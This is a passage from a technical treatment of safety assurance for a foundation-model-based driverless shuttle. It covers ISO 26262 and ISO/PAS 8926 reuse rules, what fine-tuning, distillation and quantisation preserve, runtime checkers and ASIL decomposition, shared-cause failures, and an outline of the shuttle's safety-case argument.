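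Here χ² is a value from a statistical table that depends on the number of failures and the desired confidence. With no failures, the formula gives the rule of three again, but ISO 26262 requires only 70% confidence, which lowers the factor from 3 to 1.2. The ASIL D limit is one incident in a billion hours, so the candidate needs 1.2 billion hours without an incident. The 20 shuttles would take 12,000 years to drive that long, but a million cars each driving an hour a day would take a little over three years.

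*Safety design concepts for statistical machine learning components* (2020) considers this route acceptable for learned components, since many safety standards already contain it. The shuttle, however, does not meet the condition that the record must come from the same part in comparable use. The small model is new, and the hours people have spent chatting with the model it was derived from include no driving. A carmaker that kept one driving model unchanged for years would have a better claim, although Analog Devices lists several weaknesses in such records. For example, users may not report minor failures, and software may fail only on one particular set of inputs, but fail every time it receives them.

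The newest route is ISO's *Road vehicles — Functional safety — Use of pre-existing software architectural elements* (2024), or ISO/PAS 8926, for software that nobody developed to ISO 26262. Developers grade the software's provenance from P1, for a recognised development process, to P3, for a process with gaps that they can neither accept nor mitigate. They grade its complexity from C1, for software with no sign of high complexity, to C3, for complexity that they can neither accept nor manage. The two grades determine what they have to do:

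| | P1 | P2 | P3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| C1 | Class I | Class I | Class II |
| C2 | Class II | Class II | Class II |
| C3 | Class II | Class II | Not recommended |

Class I software goes through the ordinary qualification process, and Class II software needs additional safety activities. ISO defines complexity partly by how hard the software is to understand and verify, so a network with billions of parameters belongs in C3 unless its developers can justify a lower grade. If its provider also followed no recognised development standard and cannot make up for that, the software is rated P3 and C3, the only combination that ISO does not recommend for functional safety. A model from a provider with a well-documented process could reach Class II, but the developers would still have to show that unused functions do not interfere with safety. For the shuttle, those functions include any remaining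 ability to read slogans.

All of this applies to a specific version and configuration. The general model is never installed in the shuttle, and the developers made the small model themselves, so neither is pre-existing software in the vehicle. The document is better suited to the conventional software that runs the network, and ISO's examples include operating systems and device drivers.

The rules may change in the next edition of ISO 26262. The comment period for the second working draft of Part 8 closed in March 2026, according to ISO. Omnex (2026), a consultancy, expects publication in the second quarter of 2028 and lists machine learning validation among the gaps the committees have to address.

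### What fine-tuning preserves

The reuse rules all require the part to stay the same, but the shuttle's developers change the model three times before it reaches the road. Suppose the provider has shown that the general model recognises police officers in street scenes. The developers then fine-tune it on driving recordings.

In *The Blind Spot of Adaptation*, Mao, Wang and colleagues (2026) measured how much general models forget when they are adapted for driving. They ranked street scenes by the rarity of their contents, such as police officers and geese, kept 1,000 of them, and had people check and correct the labels. They asked each model to name the noteworthy objects in the scenes. A language model then gave one point for each object the answer clearly identified and half a point for a vague mention. The driving models scored between 30% and 74% as high as the general models they were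 built from.

| Driving model | Rare objects, before and after | Driving questions, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| ReCogDrive, 8 billion parameters | 55.2 → 41.3 | 42.4 → 45.5 |
| ReCogDrive, 2 billion parameters | 50.8 → 36.1 | 31.5 → 42.2 |
| ImpromptuVLA, 7 billion parameters | 47.7 → 32.2 | 31.0 → 46.3 |

After fine-tuning, each of these models answered questions about traffic better but lost at least a quarter of its score on rare objects. A developer who tested only on traffic questions would miss this loss.

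The test may overstate the loss because it counts only what a model writes. A fine-tuned model that has learned to give short answers may detect the geese without mentioning them. This hardly matters for the safety case, since the provider's figure is also based on written answers and the developers cannot assume that it still holds after fine-tuning.

*TwinBrainVLA* (2026) reports an extreme case in which training on robot movements reduced the score of Qwen3-VL, a general-purpose model, from 88.87% to 0.04% on POPE, a test of whether a named object is in a picture. Random guessing would score about 50%, because the questions have yes-or-no answers. The model had probably stopped answering in the expected form, so the score does not show how much it could still recognise.

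Training methods that change a model less can preserve more of its pretrained abilities in some cases. LoRA, for example, freezes a model's original parameters and trains a small set of additional ones. *Actions as Language* (2025) combined LoRA with robot commands written as ordinary language, and found in more than 800 robot experiments that the model kept its core abilities. But when Mao and colleagues used LoRA on driving data, six models kept only 43% to 71% of their scores on rare objects. One of those models kept 64.6% with LoRA, hardly more than the 64.3% it kept when all its parameters were trained.

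Another option is to leave the general model unchanged and train only the part that produces actions. *AutoMoT* (2026) describes a driving model built this way, and also tests what happens when the general part is fine-tuned on driving data. Fine-tuning raised the score for reasoning about alternative driving plans from 18.2 to 67.8, but lowered the score for counting objects in pictures from 81.4 to 52.4 and the score for questions about infographics, which require reading, from 89.3 to 50.2. It weakened the model's ability to read, which the shuttle's developers would be happy to lose, but did not remove it.

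Developers cannot assume that a training step will have the same effect on two models. In *A Failure-Driven Data Flywheel for Post-Training Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026), additional training on recorded driving raised the share of simulated conflicts that ReCogDrive passed safely from 15.3% to 42.9%, but lowered AutoVLA's share from 59.5% to 22.7%. Both models reached around 80% or more after later training in which they drove in the simulator and learned from the results.

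### What distillation preserves

The developers train a small student model to imitate the fine-tuned model, which serves as the teacher. The student may stop correctly for officers in the scenes it trained on, but the developers also want it to handle glare, dirt and unusual uniforms as well as the teacher does.

A more robust teacher model often fails to make its student model more resistant to deliberately altered inputs, and sometimes makes it less resistant (Lee and Chung, 2026, *Toward Understanding Adversarial Distillation*). Lee and Chung trace this to training examples that the student cannot learn to handle robustly. If the teacher gives confident answers on these examples, the student memorises meaningless noise to match them, and the noise eventually overwhelms what the student had learned. A teacher that is uncertain about the same examples does less damage.

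Making a student larger may not be enough to preserve its teacher's robustness. *Sample-wise Adaptive Weighting for Transfer Consistency in Adversarial Distillation* (2025) found no consistent trend when it sorted the results by the teacher's architecture, and concluded that the difference in capacity cannot fully explain the failures. According to *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (2026), several methods, such as including altered inputs in the distillation data, can pass on part of a teacher's robustness. None of these results concerns driving, so they give the shuttle's developers a reason to measure robustness again but no figure to use instead of a new measurement.

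The choice of scenes matters too, because the shuttle's student learns only one of the teacher's many tasks. Suppose a patrol car with flashing lights stands beside the officer in nearly every distillation scene. The teacher may respond to the raised hand while the student learns to stop for the lights, and both would produce the same trajectories on those scenes. *Investigating the Robustness of Subtask Distillation under Spurious Correlation* (2026) tested distillation with misleading patterns of this kind in the training images. Some methods were much more robust than others, and the results suggest that the student has to match how the teacher reaches a prediction as well as the prediction itself. The shuttle's developers can check which cue the student uses by staging scenes with only the officer or only the patrol car.

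### What quantisation preserves

Quantisation looks like the least harmful of the three steps. In *Evaluating the Impact of Post-Training Quantization on Reliable VQA with Multimodal LLMs* (2026), models quantised to 4 bits stayed within about two percentage points of full precision when answering questions about images, but at 3 bits their confidence in their answers became severely unstable.

A small change in accuracy can conceal a larger number of changed answers, because answers that become wrong can be offset by others that become right. *Calibrate the Decisions That Change the Future* (2026) therefore counts both kinds of change, which it calls "flips". Suppose the unquantised student fails in three of 3,000 staged encounters and the quantised copy also fails in three, but with different officers. Accuracy is unchanged, although six outcomes have flipped. If the developers had dealt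 with the original three failures by taking those junctions off the route, the junctions where the quantised copy fails would still be on it.

Some changes do not show up in a model's answers. *BEFORE THE FLIP* (2026) measured the gap between a model's scores for "yes" and "no", and found that quantisation changed the gap even when the answer stayed the same. If the shuttle's planner scores several possible paths, stopping may still score highest after quantisation but by a smaller margin, so a little glare could change the result.

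Quantisation can improve some properties of a model and worsen others. *Less Precise Can Be More Reliable* (2025) applied 16 quantisation methods to ten vision-language models that do not generate text. In some of them, quantisation made the model's confidence more accurate and improved its resistance to noise. It also worsened performance on data unlike the training data and made the models rely more on misleading patterns, such as a patrol car beside a police officer.

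The number format of a quantised model can matter as much as the number of bits. In *A Semantic Observer Layer for Autonomous Vehicles*, Runwal, Gajare and colleagues (2026) used a quantised model to watch for unusual hazards once or twice a second. They report a "recall collapse (10.6%)" with a 4-bit format called NF4, where recall is the share of hazards the model finds, and treat it as a hard limit on deployment. They used a different 4-bit format to reach their target speed. A safety case that recorded only "4-bit quantisation" would therefore omit the format, which affects the result.

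### What carries over to the finished planner

After three such steps, an upstream result is at best a prediction about the planner. Some predictions are still worth having, because they tell the developers where to look:

| Evidence about the general model | What carries over | Condition | How to recheck it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data records | Which places, dates and kinds of scene the model learned from | They cover the exact version, and the developers add their own fine-tuning and distillation data | Search the records for test scenes, and test conditions with little data |
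| Benchmark scores | A guess about which abilities the planner may have | The benchmark resembles the shuttle's task, and its images were not in the training data | Turn the ability into a driving requirement and test the trajectories |
| Red-team findings | Kinds of input that provoke bad behaviour | The shuttle's sensors can receive such an input | Stage the input, for example as writing on a van |
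| Known failure modes | A possible cause to enter in the hazard analysis | The failure could affect a trajectory | Compare scenes with and without the trigger |
| Robustness results | Which disturbances to test first | The disturbance can occur on the shuttle's routes | Repeat the test with the quantised planner on the vehicle's computer |

Benchmark scores are the hardest to recheck directly, because the planner produces only trajectories and cannot answer the questions used to test the general model. If a provider reports a score of 98% for recognising officers, the developers have no comparable figure for the planner until they observe whether the shuttle stops for them.

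### Whether defects transfer more reliably than strengths

Safety engineers might assume, as a simple rule, that a model inherits the defects of the model it was derived from but not its strengths. There is some evidence that defects are inherited. *Assuring the Machine Learning Lifecycle* (2019) warns that reusing a trained model can transfer its faults, and *Beyond Reconstruction Loss in Post-Training Quantization* (2026) shows quantised models repeating the original model's wrong answers and adding new ones.

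But further training can also remove defects. The general part of AutoMoT reasoned poorly about alternative plans until fine-tuning, and ReCogDrive handled conflicts more safely after additional training. The rule is unproven as a claim about how often transfer occurs, and it may well be false.

The developers could measure transfer by comparing teacher and student on 10,000 scenes. Suppose the teacher is right in 9,900 and wrong in 100. The student is right in 99% of the scenes the teacher gets right, and wrong in 60% of those the teacher gets wrong. Strengths have transferred more reliably than defects, but the student still makes 159 errors, of which 60 are inherited and 99 are new. A list of the teacher's failures would include fewer than half of the student's errors, and a 99% transfer rate is far too low to support a requirement of 999 correct scenes in 1,000.

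The rule is still right as a policy because wrongly assuming that the planner inherited a defect wastes a few tests, while wrongly assuming that it inherited a strength may lead to a child being hit. A defect is also easier to check. Replaying a single scene can confirm it, but supporting the claim that the planner nearly always stops takes thousands of encounters.

### Shared descent as a common cause

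Evidence that developers gather themselves can also be weaker if their testing tools are built from the same model as the planner. Waymo adapts one foundation model into a driver, a simulator that creates test scenes and a critic that looks for bad driving in recordings. An improvement to the foundation model can benefit all three, and the critic can examine far more driving than people could.

Building the driver, simulator and critic from one foundation model also creates the possibility of a common cause, meaning one gap that makes several safeguards fail together. McDermid and colleagues warn that two models trained on the same data will probably have similar limitations, and that the same may be true of a model and a safeguard adapted from one base model. If the foundation model had never learned to distinguish a mirrored van from the empty road it reflects, the driver might steer into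 the van, the simulator might never generate one, and the critic might grade the recording as normal driving.

Repeated improvement makes such a gap harder to notice. Suppose a driver has 100 kinds of failure, 10 of which come from gaps it shares with the critic. In each round, the critic finds 95% of the other 90 and none of the 10, and engineers fix everything it finds. About 14 kinds remain after one round, and almost exactly 10 after two. The critic cannot detect those 10, so it now reports nothing, which looks like success.

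Waymo has several safeguards against this besides its onboard validation layer. The foundation model produces structured outputs, such as a list of objects and the road layout, which other software can check more easily than a network's internal signals. Waymo trains on its own driverless journeys as well as in simulation, and it releases a new version only after confirming "the absence of unreasonable risk" under its safety framework.

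The protection the validation layer offers depends on its inputs. Waymo's description lists "signals for trajectory validation" among the outputs of the foundation model's decoder, so at least part of the check may miss the same things the model misses. Lidar and radar help because they can detect a solid van regardless of what it reflects, provided later processing keeps that information.

Real driving is a more independent test, but the critic selects the events from which the driver learns, so some evidence has to come from outside the critic. Waymo reports well over 100 million driverless miles with less than a tenth as many serious-injury crashes as human drivers, and the crash count does not depend on what the critic flags. The Austin school district's list of illegal passes was also independent of the critic. Such records are strong evidence against frequent shared failures, but they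 reveal a rare one only after it has happened.

The shuttle's developers can look for shared gaps before release. They could ask people who have not seen any model's output to pick out 200 examples of bad driving from raw recordings, then count how many the critic misses. If it misses 5% overall but 40% of the examples involving unusual vehicles, they need another way to find those failures. Buying a critic from a different company would help less than it seems if both companies trained on much the same internet data.

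### What the EU AI Act makes providers pass on

The developers can do more of this checking if they know how the provider built and tested the general model. Since August 2025, Article 53 of the EU AI Act has required providers of general-purpose models to give documentation to companies that plan to build the models into their own AI systems. The documentation must let those companies understand what the model can and cannot do.

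Annex XII of the Act sets the minimum contents. They include the model's intended tasks, its architecture and number of parameters, the format and maximum size of its inputs and outputs, and the technical means of integrating it. The provider must also describe the type and origin of the training data and how it selected that data.

This covers part of the first row of the table above. The annex does not require failure rates, red-team results or a list of known defects. Providers of the most capable models must document their evaluations and adversarial tests for the authorities, but not for customers. Providers of free and open-source models do not have to inform integrators unless the model is capable enough to pose what the Act calls a systemic risk.

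It is also unclear whether a company that only distils a student from a model is "integrating" that model. The Act leaves most requirements for AI in type-approved vehicles to vehicle legislation, so it does not oblige the shuttle's developers to obtain the missing evidence either. They would have to negotiate for that evidence in their contract with the provider.

### The shuttle's inheritance decision

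The developers decide that no claim about how the planner drives will rest on evidence about the general model. They write:

- Accepted as a record: the general model's exact version, the provider's description of its training data, and the developers' own log of fine-tuning, distillation and quantisation, including the number format.
- Accepted as grounds for doubt: every known defect and red-team finding that could affect a trajectory. The developers treat the planner as having the defect until tests on the quantised version show otherwise.
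- Accepted as a guide to testing: benchmark and robustness results, which help to decide what to test first but do not reduce the number of encounters.
- Rejected: hours of use in other products, and any score that the provider measured before the last change to the model.
- Shared ancestors: a list of every model that labels, generates or grades test scenes and comes from the same family as the planner. People label the final test set themselves.

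In the GSN diagram, the provider's documents are context for the hazard analysis and the test plan. The only solutions under the claim that the shuttle stops for a police officer are tests of the quantised planner, so the claim still requires all 3,000 encounters.

The developers would reconsider if a provider sold them a finished driving model with a component safety case and they installed it unchanged. They could compare the provider's test conditions with their own streets and rerun a sample of the provider's tests. If their results matched the provider's, they could count some of the provider's encounters towards the 3,000, at a reduced weight that they would have to justify.

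## Runtime checks on the model's output

The shuttle's developers rejected the provider's evidence, so they have to test the planner themselves, and they cannot drive far enough to prove that its worst errors are acceptably rare. They can reduce how much they have to prove about the planner by adding a runtime checker, a separate component that accepts, rejects or replaces the model's output while the vehicle drives. The model can then be too complex to verify fully, as long as engineers can verify that the checker catches its dangerous errors.

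### How a checker moves the burden of proof

Ten times a second, the shuttle's planner proposes a trajectory based on its camera images. The checker uses lidar and radar data, which the planner does not receive, to locate free space and measure how fast other road users are moving. It then calculates whether the shuttle would keep a safe distance on that trajectory. If so, the trajectory goes to the steering and brakes. If not, the shuttle follows a stopping path that passed the same check a moment earlier.

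Such distance rules often come from Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), a set of formulas based on worst-case assumptions about braking and response times. Yang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *VLM-CASE*, calculate the smallest safe gap to the vehicle ahead, in good visibility, as

vρ + ½aρ² + (v + aρ)² ÷ 2b − v_L² ÷ 2b_L

Suppose the vehicle ahead is travelling at speed v_L and suddenly brakes at b_L. The shuttle, travelling at v, keeps accelerating at a during its response time ρ and then brakes at b. If both are travelling at 50 km/h, the shuttle takes half a second to respond, and a, b and b_L are 1, 3 and 8 m/s², the gap must be at least about 30 metres. An engineer can check this calculation by hand, but can't do the same for the computations of a network with two billion parameters.

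The developers accept 100 serious injuries per billion hours, or 10⁻⁷ an hour. To show this by driving alone, the fleet would need 30 million hours without such an injury, or 300 years. With a checker, they can instead make two smaller claims: that the planner proposes a trajectory that would seriously injure someone at most 10⁻⁴ times an hour, and that the checker misses at most one such trajectory in 1,000. By the rule of three, the first claim takes 30,000 hours without a dangerous proposal, which the fleet drives in under four months. The second takes 3,000 dangerous trajectories, all of which the checker must catch. Together they give

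10⁻⁴ × 10⁻³ = 10⁻⁷ per hour

The developers have 95% confidence in each claim but only about 90% in both together, so they need roughly a quarter more evidence for each claim to reach 95% confidence in both. They also cannot neglect the planner, because if the planner made a dangerous error every hour, the checker could miss only one in 10 million of those errors.

### Validation, arbitration and monitoring

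Waymo's onboard validation layer can veto a trajectory. Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) describes it as a "separate, AI-based safety system" that checks every proposed trajectory against physical limits and traffic laws. The layer incorporates reinforcement learning and reasoning inspired by generative AI, so it is more complex than the basic design calls for. A learned checker can probably apply traffic laws in more situations than a few distance formulas can, but Waymo then has to prove that the checker works, using the same kinds of test as for the driving model. Waymo calls the layer independent, although the foundation model's decoder produces some of the signals for validation. Neither of Waymo's two descriptions of the layer gives the rate at which it misses unsafe trajectories.

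According to Nikkei Business, NVIDIA's arbitration layer evaluates trajectories from two complete driving systems, a classical stack and a reasoning stack, and selects one in real time. NVIDIA describes the classical stack as safety-certified, and the technology site TechDefused reports that its decisions are fully traceable. The car therefore always has a second trajectory and does not have to stop whenever the arbitration layer rejects one.

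It is hard to decide which stack to trust when the two disagree. If a burning car blocks the lane, the reasoning stack might propose crossing a solid line to get away from it, while the classical stack proposes waiting behind it. If the arbitration layer always selects the classical trajectory, the reasoning model is useless in the rare situations NVIDIA built it for. If it selects the reasoning model's trajectory, the car relies on the component that nobody has proved. A sensible compromise is to use the reasoning model's trajectory only if it passes fixed safety rules, and NVIDIA offers "deterministic, rule-based functions" as guardrails, but the developers have to show that those rules are sufficient. Early experience will not show whether they are sufficient for a driverless vehicle, because Mercedes-Benz's chief executive described the car his company built with NVIDIA as a Level 2 system,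 according to Constellation Research's *A look at how Mercedes Benz, Nvidia collaborated on autonomous vehicles* (2026), and in such a system a driver is supposed to catch what the arbitration layer misses.

HySAFE-AI, the framework behind the failure tables, divides the check between two components. A policy monitor estimates whether the model is reliable in the current scene, for example by detecting unfamiliar inputs. A safety evaluator applies rules and physics to the trajectory itself. An arbitrator then selects the trajectory with the highest confidence among those that pass both checks. Pitale and colleagues recalculated their risk priority numbers after adding these components and several measures during development:

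| AI failure | Added measure | Detection score | Risk priority number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hallucination caused by quantisation | Policy monitor calibrated for the quantised model | 4 → 1 | 252 → 63 |
| Failure of reasoning over time | Consistency checks on trajectories | 4 → 1 | 252 → 63 |
| Outdated dataset | New data and model updates | 4 → 1 | 216 → 54 |
| Hallucination | Estimate of the network's uncertainty | 3 → 1 | 162 → 54 |
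| Missed features caused by quantisation | Training that simulates quantisation | 3 → 1 | 150 → 50 |
| Ignored physical limits | Physics-based check | 3 → 1 | 150 → 50 |
| Misinterpreted meaning | Learned check of the trajectory against the command | 2 → 1 | 100 → 50 |
| Corrupted training data | Checks on labels and sensor calibration | 2 → 1 | 80 → 40 |

Only the detection score changes, and it falls to 1, the best possible score, in every row. The table therefore assumes that each measure works almost perfectly. If the monitor for quantised models reduced the score only to 2, the first result would double to 126. Three of the measures (new data, different training and data checks) take effect before the software reaches the road, so they should make failures rarer and lower the occurrence score, not the detection score. The new numbers are reasonable targets for the checks, but they are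 not evidence that the checks meet them.

### When one cause defeats both

Pitale and colleagues also show the benefit in a fault tree, where an accident that previously needed one failure now needs two or more. Whether two failures together are much rarer than one depends on how often they have the same cause.

Suppose 5% of the planner's dangerous errors have a cause that also blinds the checker. The checker misses all of these and one in 1,000 of the rest:

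10⁻⁴ × (0.05 + 0.95 × 0.001) ≈ 5 × 10⁻⁶ per hour

This is about fifty times the rate for independent errors. Improving the checker hardly helps, because even if it caught every error that isn't shared, the rate would still be 5 × 10⁻⁶. To stay within twice the original target, the developers have to keep the shared portion to about one error in 1,000.

The developers cannot measure that portion with made-up errors. If they bend 3,000 safe trajectories towards pedestrians, the checker may catch them all because its sensors detect those pedestrians. But the planner's own errors may cluster in scenes that are also difficult for the checker. The developers therefore need 3,000 real errors. At 10⁻⁴ errors an hour, the planner would take 30 million hours to make them, and the developers added the checker to avoid running the planner for that long.

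Developers can find real planner errors faster by testing the planner in difficult scenes on the track and in simulation. If they collect 200 errors and the checker catches every one, they can claim that it misses fewer than 1.5% of errors. That limit allows up to 1.5 × 10⁻⁶ missed errors an hour, still 15 times the target. The simulator must also reproduce the lidar and radar realistically, or the tests won't reveal causes that make the planner and checker fail together.

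The rest of the argument has to come from the design. It is better to give the checker different sensors and a different task than to hire a second team to write another version of the same software. A second version is not enough because independent teams tend to make the same mistakes, as *On the Application of ISO 26262 in Control Design for Automated Vehicles* points out. The checker could, for example, measure whether something solid is in the way instead of recognising what it is.

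### What ASIL decomposition requires

ISO 26262 has a formal rule, called ASIL decomposition, for sharing a safety requirement between two redundant components. Jama Software's *What Is an Automotive Safety Integrity Level (ASIL)?*, a guide from a company that sells engineering software, lists the permitted combinations. Engineers can split an ASIL D requirement into C and A, B and B, or D and QM, and an ASIL B requirement into B and QM or A and A.

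The combination of D and QM suits a checked model. The checker must meet the full ASIL D requirements, while the planner needs only ordinary quality management. Developers would much rather apply the strictest methods to a short program than to a neural network. The rule allows this split only under two conditions.

Developers can decompose a requirement between the planner and the checker only if each can meet it alone. A checker with lidar can meet a requirement to avoid hitting a pedestrian on the shuttle's path by braking, whatever the planner proposes. It cannot meet a requirement to stop for a police officer's signal, because it does not recognise signals. The developers therefore cannot decompose that requirement, and the planner keeps the ASIL B or D from the hazard analysis unless another component can recognise the officer.

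The components must also be sufficiently independent. Jama Software warns that sharing a processor or power supply invalidates the split, so each component has to meet the original level alone. When components of different levels run on the same computer, developers also have to keep them from interfering with each other by protecting each program's memory and using a watchdog to make sure each one runs on time.

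An ASIL concerns faults, so two components can satisfy this rule and still perform poorly in the same conditions. *On the Application of ISO 26262* does not resolve this problem, but *Extension and Application of ASIL-Decomposition and related DFA for AD systems* (2019) proposes extending the search for shared faults to the performance limits that ISO 21448 covers. The shuttle's developers could test whether each known weakness of the planner, such as difficulty with low sun or unfamiliar uniforms, also affects the checker.

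*Towards Safety-Compliant Transformer Architectures for Automotive Systems* (Kirchner, Purschke et al., 2026) proposes building redundancy into the neural network. Separate branches process the camera and lidar data and feed a shared internal representation, so that one branch can continue if the other fails. The implementation, however, converts the lidar data into a depth map aligned with the camera image and processes them together in a single network. A calibration error or a gap in that network could therefore affect both inputs. The paper leaves verifying independence to future work, so the design may tolerate a failed camera but does not yet justify a lower ASIL.

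### Errors of meaning

A distance rule would let the shuttle drive on against an officer's signal as long as the junction is still empty.

*Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving* (2026) shows the same limitation in an experiment with faults that affected a vehicle's mission, such as violations of restricted regions. Two collision-oriented monitors responded to nearby dangers but detected none of the missions that had become impossible to complete. With either monitor, the vehicle completed about 44% of its missions, the same as with the faulty planner alone. A monitor that checked whether the mission was still feasible raised this to 73%. A monitor catches only violations of the rules it contains, and adding a rule helps only if the vehicle can tell when the rule applies.

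The developers can make the checker account for the meaning of some signals without using another foundation model. When the shuttle's police-officer detector or a separate traffic-light detector reports a reason to stop, the checker can treat the stop line as a solid wall and reject every trajectory that crosses it, so it only has to check distances. This works for officers and red lights because the developers listed them as reasons to stop, but it doesn't cover a resident who waves frantically because the road ahead has collapsed.

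A VLM might understand the resident. *Self-Improving Embodied Agents* (2026) surveys robots that use foundation models in this way. In a system called DoReMi, the planner specifies conditions that must remain true during each action, and a VLM checks them at short intervals. For the shuttle, one condition could be that nobody is signalling it to stop. DoReMi succeeded far more often than a system that reconsidered its plan only after finishing each action.

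Waymo says VLMs are too slow for real-time control and uses them for high-level hints about situations such as an officer's hand signals. AESOP, another system in the survey, works around the delay. A fast component flags an anomaly, and the controller keeps the possible fallbacks available while a slower model chooses one. The robot reached its recovery area in every test scenario. The shuttle could similarly slow down as soon as a scene looks unusual. If the VLM takes 1.2 seconds, the shuttle travels 17 metres at 50 km/h but 10 metres at 30 km/h.

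The larger problem is that the VLM's errors may not be independent of the planner's. If the VLM comes from the same family as the planner's teacher, the example's 5% figure for shared errors could be far too low for semantic errors. The developers would also have to show that a second foundation model is safe.

*Drive the Thoughts* (2026) checks whether a driving model's trajectory matches the manoeuvre it describes in words. This can catch a model that writes "stop" and then drives on. But a model that overlooks the officer may write "continue, the light is green" and drive on, and the check would miss the error because the words and trajectory agree. The check also can't be used on the shuttle's planner, which writes no explanation.

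Keeping the rules outside the model still matters. In an experiment with a Spot robot, a system called Safety Chip enforced rules separately from the planner, and the robot remained safe as the number of rules grew. It did not remain safe when the researchers put the rules in the planner's prompt instead. The method relied on experts to check the formal version of each rule, and it offers no protection against a hazard that no rule covers.

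### False alarms and unsafe stops

The shuttle's planner produces 36,000 trajectories an hour. If the checker wrongly rejects only one in a million, each shuttle brakes for no reason about once every 28 hours, and the fleet does so about ten times a day. If one such stop in 100,000 seriously injures someone, perhaps a standing passenger or a cyclist close behind, the rate is

0.036 × 10⁻⁵ = 3.6 × 10⁻⁷ serious injuries per hour

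This alone is more than three times the developers' limit for all serious injuries. A checker can therefore catch nearly every dangerous trajectory and still cause the shuttle to exceed that limit.

The developers could require three rejections in a row before the shuttle brakes. This removes isolated false alarms but delays braking by 0.2 seconds, during which the shuttle travels almost 3 metres at full speed. It does not prevent persistent false alarms, such as those from a plastic bag that the lidar detects as solid in every frame. When the apparent danger is still far away, a gentler first response, such as releasing the accelerator, reduces the harm from a false alarm.

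The developers also need to prove separately that the stopping path is safe. *On the Application of ISO 26262* notes that the standard was written mainly for functions that become safe when they switch off, whereas an automated vehicle has to keep operating. If rejecting a trajectory makes the shuttle stop on a level crossing, the rejection replaces one hazard with another. The checker should therefore accept a trajectory only if the shuttle can still reach an acceptable stopping place even if the checker rejects the next one. Some narrow streets may have no such place, and the developers would have to remove those streets from the ODD.

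### When a model sets the checker's limits

A fixed distance rule also needs assumptions about the road's grip. On dry asphalt, a vehicle can brake at nearly 8 metres per second squared, so from 50 km/h it needs about 12 metres to stop once the brakes are fully applied. On snow with a quarter of the grip, it needs 49 metres. A single limit would therefore be dangerous on snow or make the vehicle needlessly slow on dry roads.

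In VLM-CASE, Yang and colleagues use a VLM to adjust these limits. Every two seconds, the model examines an image from the front camera and labels the road surface, weather, time of day and artificial lighting. A table, rather than the model, converts "dry", "wet" or "snow" into a friction value of 0.8, 0.4 or 0.2. The other labels determine how much extra distance the vehicle keeps in poor visibility. A conventional controller chooses the steering and braking within the resulting limits 20 times a second. The limits cover braking and steering together because a tyre that uses most of its grip to brake has little left for steering.

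The researchers tested this in the CARLA simulator with a vehicle ahead that braked hard to a stop. The full system completed all 54 runs on dry, wet and snowy roads. With the limits fixed at their values for dry roads and clear visibility, the controller completed 81.5% of runs overall but only half of those on snow, where it tended to brake and steer too hard and leave its lane. The comparison shows that adapting the limits helps, but it doesn't establish a low failure rate. The 54 runs were 18 scenarios repeated three times, and even 54 independent successes would be compatible with a failure rate of about 5%.

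The method weakens the main advantage of a checker. When the limits are fixed, engineers don't need to know anything about the foundation model to prove that the checker enforces them. In VLM-CASE, the limits are safe only if the VLM labels the road correctly. Yang and colleagues describe the vehicle's motion as formally bounded at all times, but if the model labels snow as "dry", the formula enforces a limit that is wrong for snow. The failed runs with fixed limits suggest what could happen after such a mistake.

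Before fine-tuning, the VLM got all four labels right in 42.5% of test images. After fine-tuning, it got all four right in 98.3% and the road surface right in 99.4%. At one label every two seconds, that is about six wrong surface labels in 1,000, or about ten an hour. Some of these errors would only make the vehicle too cautious, and a single wrong label may last only two seconds. But the test images came from the same simulator as the training images, and on a real road with an unfamiliar kind of ice, the model could repeat the same mistake for the whole trip. Its labels can also arrive late. If the road changes just after the camera takes an image, more than three seconds may pass before the limits change, and a vehicle at 50 km/h covers about 44 metres in that time.

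The shuttle's developers could make this method more cautious by setting the default limits for a wet road, the most slippery surface in the ODD, and letting the VLM only tighten them. A missed patch of ice would then make the shuttle no less safe than it would be without the VLM, so the safety argument could rest on the fixed limits rather than the VLM. The developers would give up the shorter distances that a correct "dry" label allows. They would also have to tighten the limits gradually, because a false "snow" label could otherwise make the shuttle brake sharply in front of a following car.

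## Assembling the argument and having it judged

The shuttle's developers now have a hazard analysis, test results and a runtime checker, each with gaps. The safety case has to connect them to a single claim about the shuttle and show which parts of that claim they don't support.

### The shuttle's argument

Published frameworks help with the upper levels of the argument. *The Open Autonomy Safety Case Framework* (Wagner and Carlan, 2024) starts from the claim that the automated driver is safe enough for its ODD. It supports this claim by arguing that the organisation deserves trust, that the vehicle is safe by design, and that the organisation deals with hazards it discovers in service. *Safety assurance argument context for automated driving* (2024), from MISRA, a consortium that writes automotive guidelines, lists the context such a claim needs: the intended use, foreseeable misuse, the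 intended users and the environment.

The outline below combines these with the split between driving inside and outside the ODD. The results are invented, and "open" marks a claim that the evidence does not yet support.

- Top claim: Release 1 of the shuttle is acceptably safe for carrying passengers without a driver on the approved routes.
  - Context: the ODD table, the role statement, and foreseeable misuse such as passengers pressing the stop button for fun.
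  - Context: "Release 1" means one exact version of the planner, checker, monitor and map.
  - Context: "Acceptably safe" means at most 100 serious injuries per billion hours.
  - Claim 1: The shuttle is acceptably safe inside its ODD.
    - Claim 1.1: The developers have identified its hazardous behaviours. Evidence: the hazard analysis and a year's log of surprising events.
    - Claim 1.2: The planner proposes a trajectory that would seriously injure someone at most once in 10,000 hours. Evidence: 30,000 hours with safety drivers and no such proposal.
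    - Claim 1.3: The checker misses at most one such trajectory in 1,000. Evidence: 200 planner errors, all caught. Open: this supports a limit of only one in 67.
    - Claim 1.4: The planner stops for a police officer's signal in at least 999 of 1,000 encounters. Evidence: 3,000 staged encounters without a failure.
    - Claim 1.5: The checker causes at most one unnecessary emergency stop in 1,000 hours. Evidence: 3,000 hours without one.
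    - Claim 1.6: Situations that nobody listed cause at most 10 serious injuries per billion hours. Open: the evidence falls short by a factor of 600.
  - Claim 2: The shuttle remains acceptably safe when it leaves its ODD.
    - Claim 2.1: It recognises that it has left. Evidence: tests of the rain sensor, map and clock. Open: nobody has measured how often the detector misses a police officer.
    - Claim 2.2: It can reach an acceptable stopping place from every point on the routes. Evidence: a survey of the routes.
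    - Claim 2.3: All 20 shuttles can stop at once without blocking emergency vehicles. Open: one remote operator cannot answer them all in a power cut.
  - Claim 3: The operator finds and corrects dangerous behaviour in service. Evidence: the monitoring plan and an audit of the operator.

In a GSN diagram, a small diamond under a goal marks it as undeveloped. Because four claims are still open, the developers cannot yet remove the safety drivers.

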